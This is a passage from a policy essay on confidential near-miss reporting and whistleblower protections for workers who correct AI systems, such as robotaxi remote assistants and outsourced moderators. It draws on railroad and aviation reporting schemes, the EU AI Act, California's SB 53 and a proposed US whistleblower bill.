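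The Confidential Close Call Reporting System for American railroads began as a pilot in 2007, according to the Federal Railroad Administration (2026). A neutral third party, now NASA, removes names from the reports. NASA explains that the railroad, the unions and the regulator agree at each site on when a report protects the worker from company discipline as well as federal penalties. Protection from company discipline matters for remote assistants, who have more reason to fear their employer than the DMV. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) reports a 41% drop in derailments caused by human factors at one site, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so the drop could have other causes.

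Lawyers may object that a detailed log could be used against the company in court. If a car injures someone at a lane closure, four hundred earlier corrections at similar closures would be strong evidence that the company knew of the problem. This risk discourages companies from keeping good records. *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting* distinguishes near misses, which mostly carry little litigation risk, from the fatal cases that hospitals must report nationally. In the Australian trial, a federal law gave some legal protection to what staff disclosed. Legislators could similarly protect workers' explanations while leaving video and vehicle data available to the courts, so that an injured person would lose no evidence that exists today.

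### Who is protected for speaking up

A worker whose reports lead to no action may consider telling a regulator or a journalist. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers as well as a company's own employees. It also overrides a confidentiality agreement if the worker had reasonable grounds to think that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. But a company is not necessarily breaking the law by using a system that makes mistakes which people then correct. A worker in Manila might also find it hard to enforce European protections against a local employer.

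The whistleblower provisions in California's SB 53 cover only employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The provisions do not cover outsourced moderators or a robotaxi company's remote assistants.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and independent contractors. Someone employed by an outsourcing firm may not count as either. US courts also presume that federal laws do not apply abroad unless Congress says so, so the bill might not protect Waymo's agents in the Philippines.

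Where no such law applies, a confidentiality agreement can forbid a worker from describing the client, the software or its error rate to outsiders. The moderator in Kazakhstan told Bloomberg that 80% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, which is the kind of figure these agreements can cover.

Parts of a better scheme already exist. Aurora tracks the safety concerns its staff raise until it has resolved them, and ASRS has had a separate form for drone operators since 2021. The drone form is a close model for remote assistants, because drone crews also work at a distance from the machine and can report hazards that have not hurt anyone. A robotaxi version would need someone other than NHTSA or the DMV to receive the reports, since both can penalize the companies. It would also need an agreement like the railroads' to stop employers from punishing people who report.
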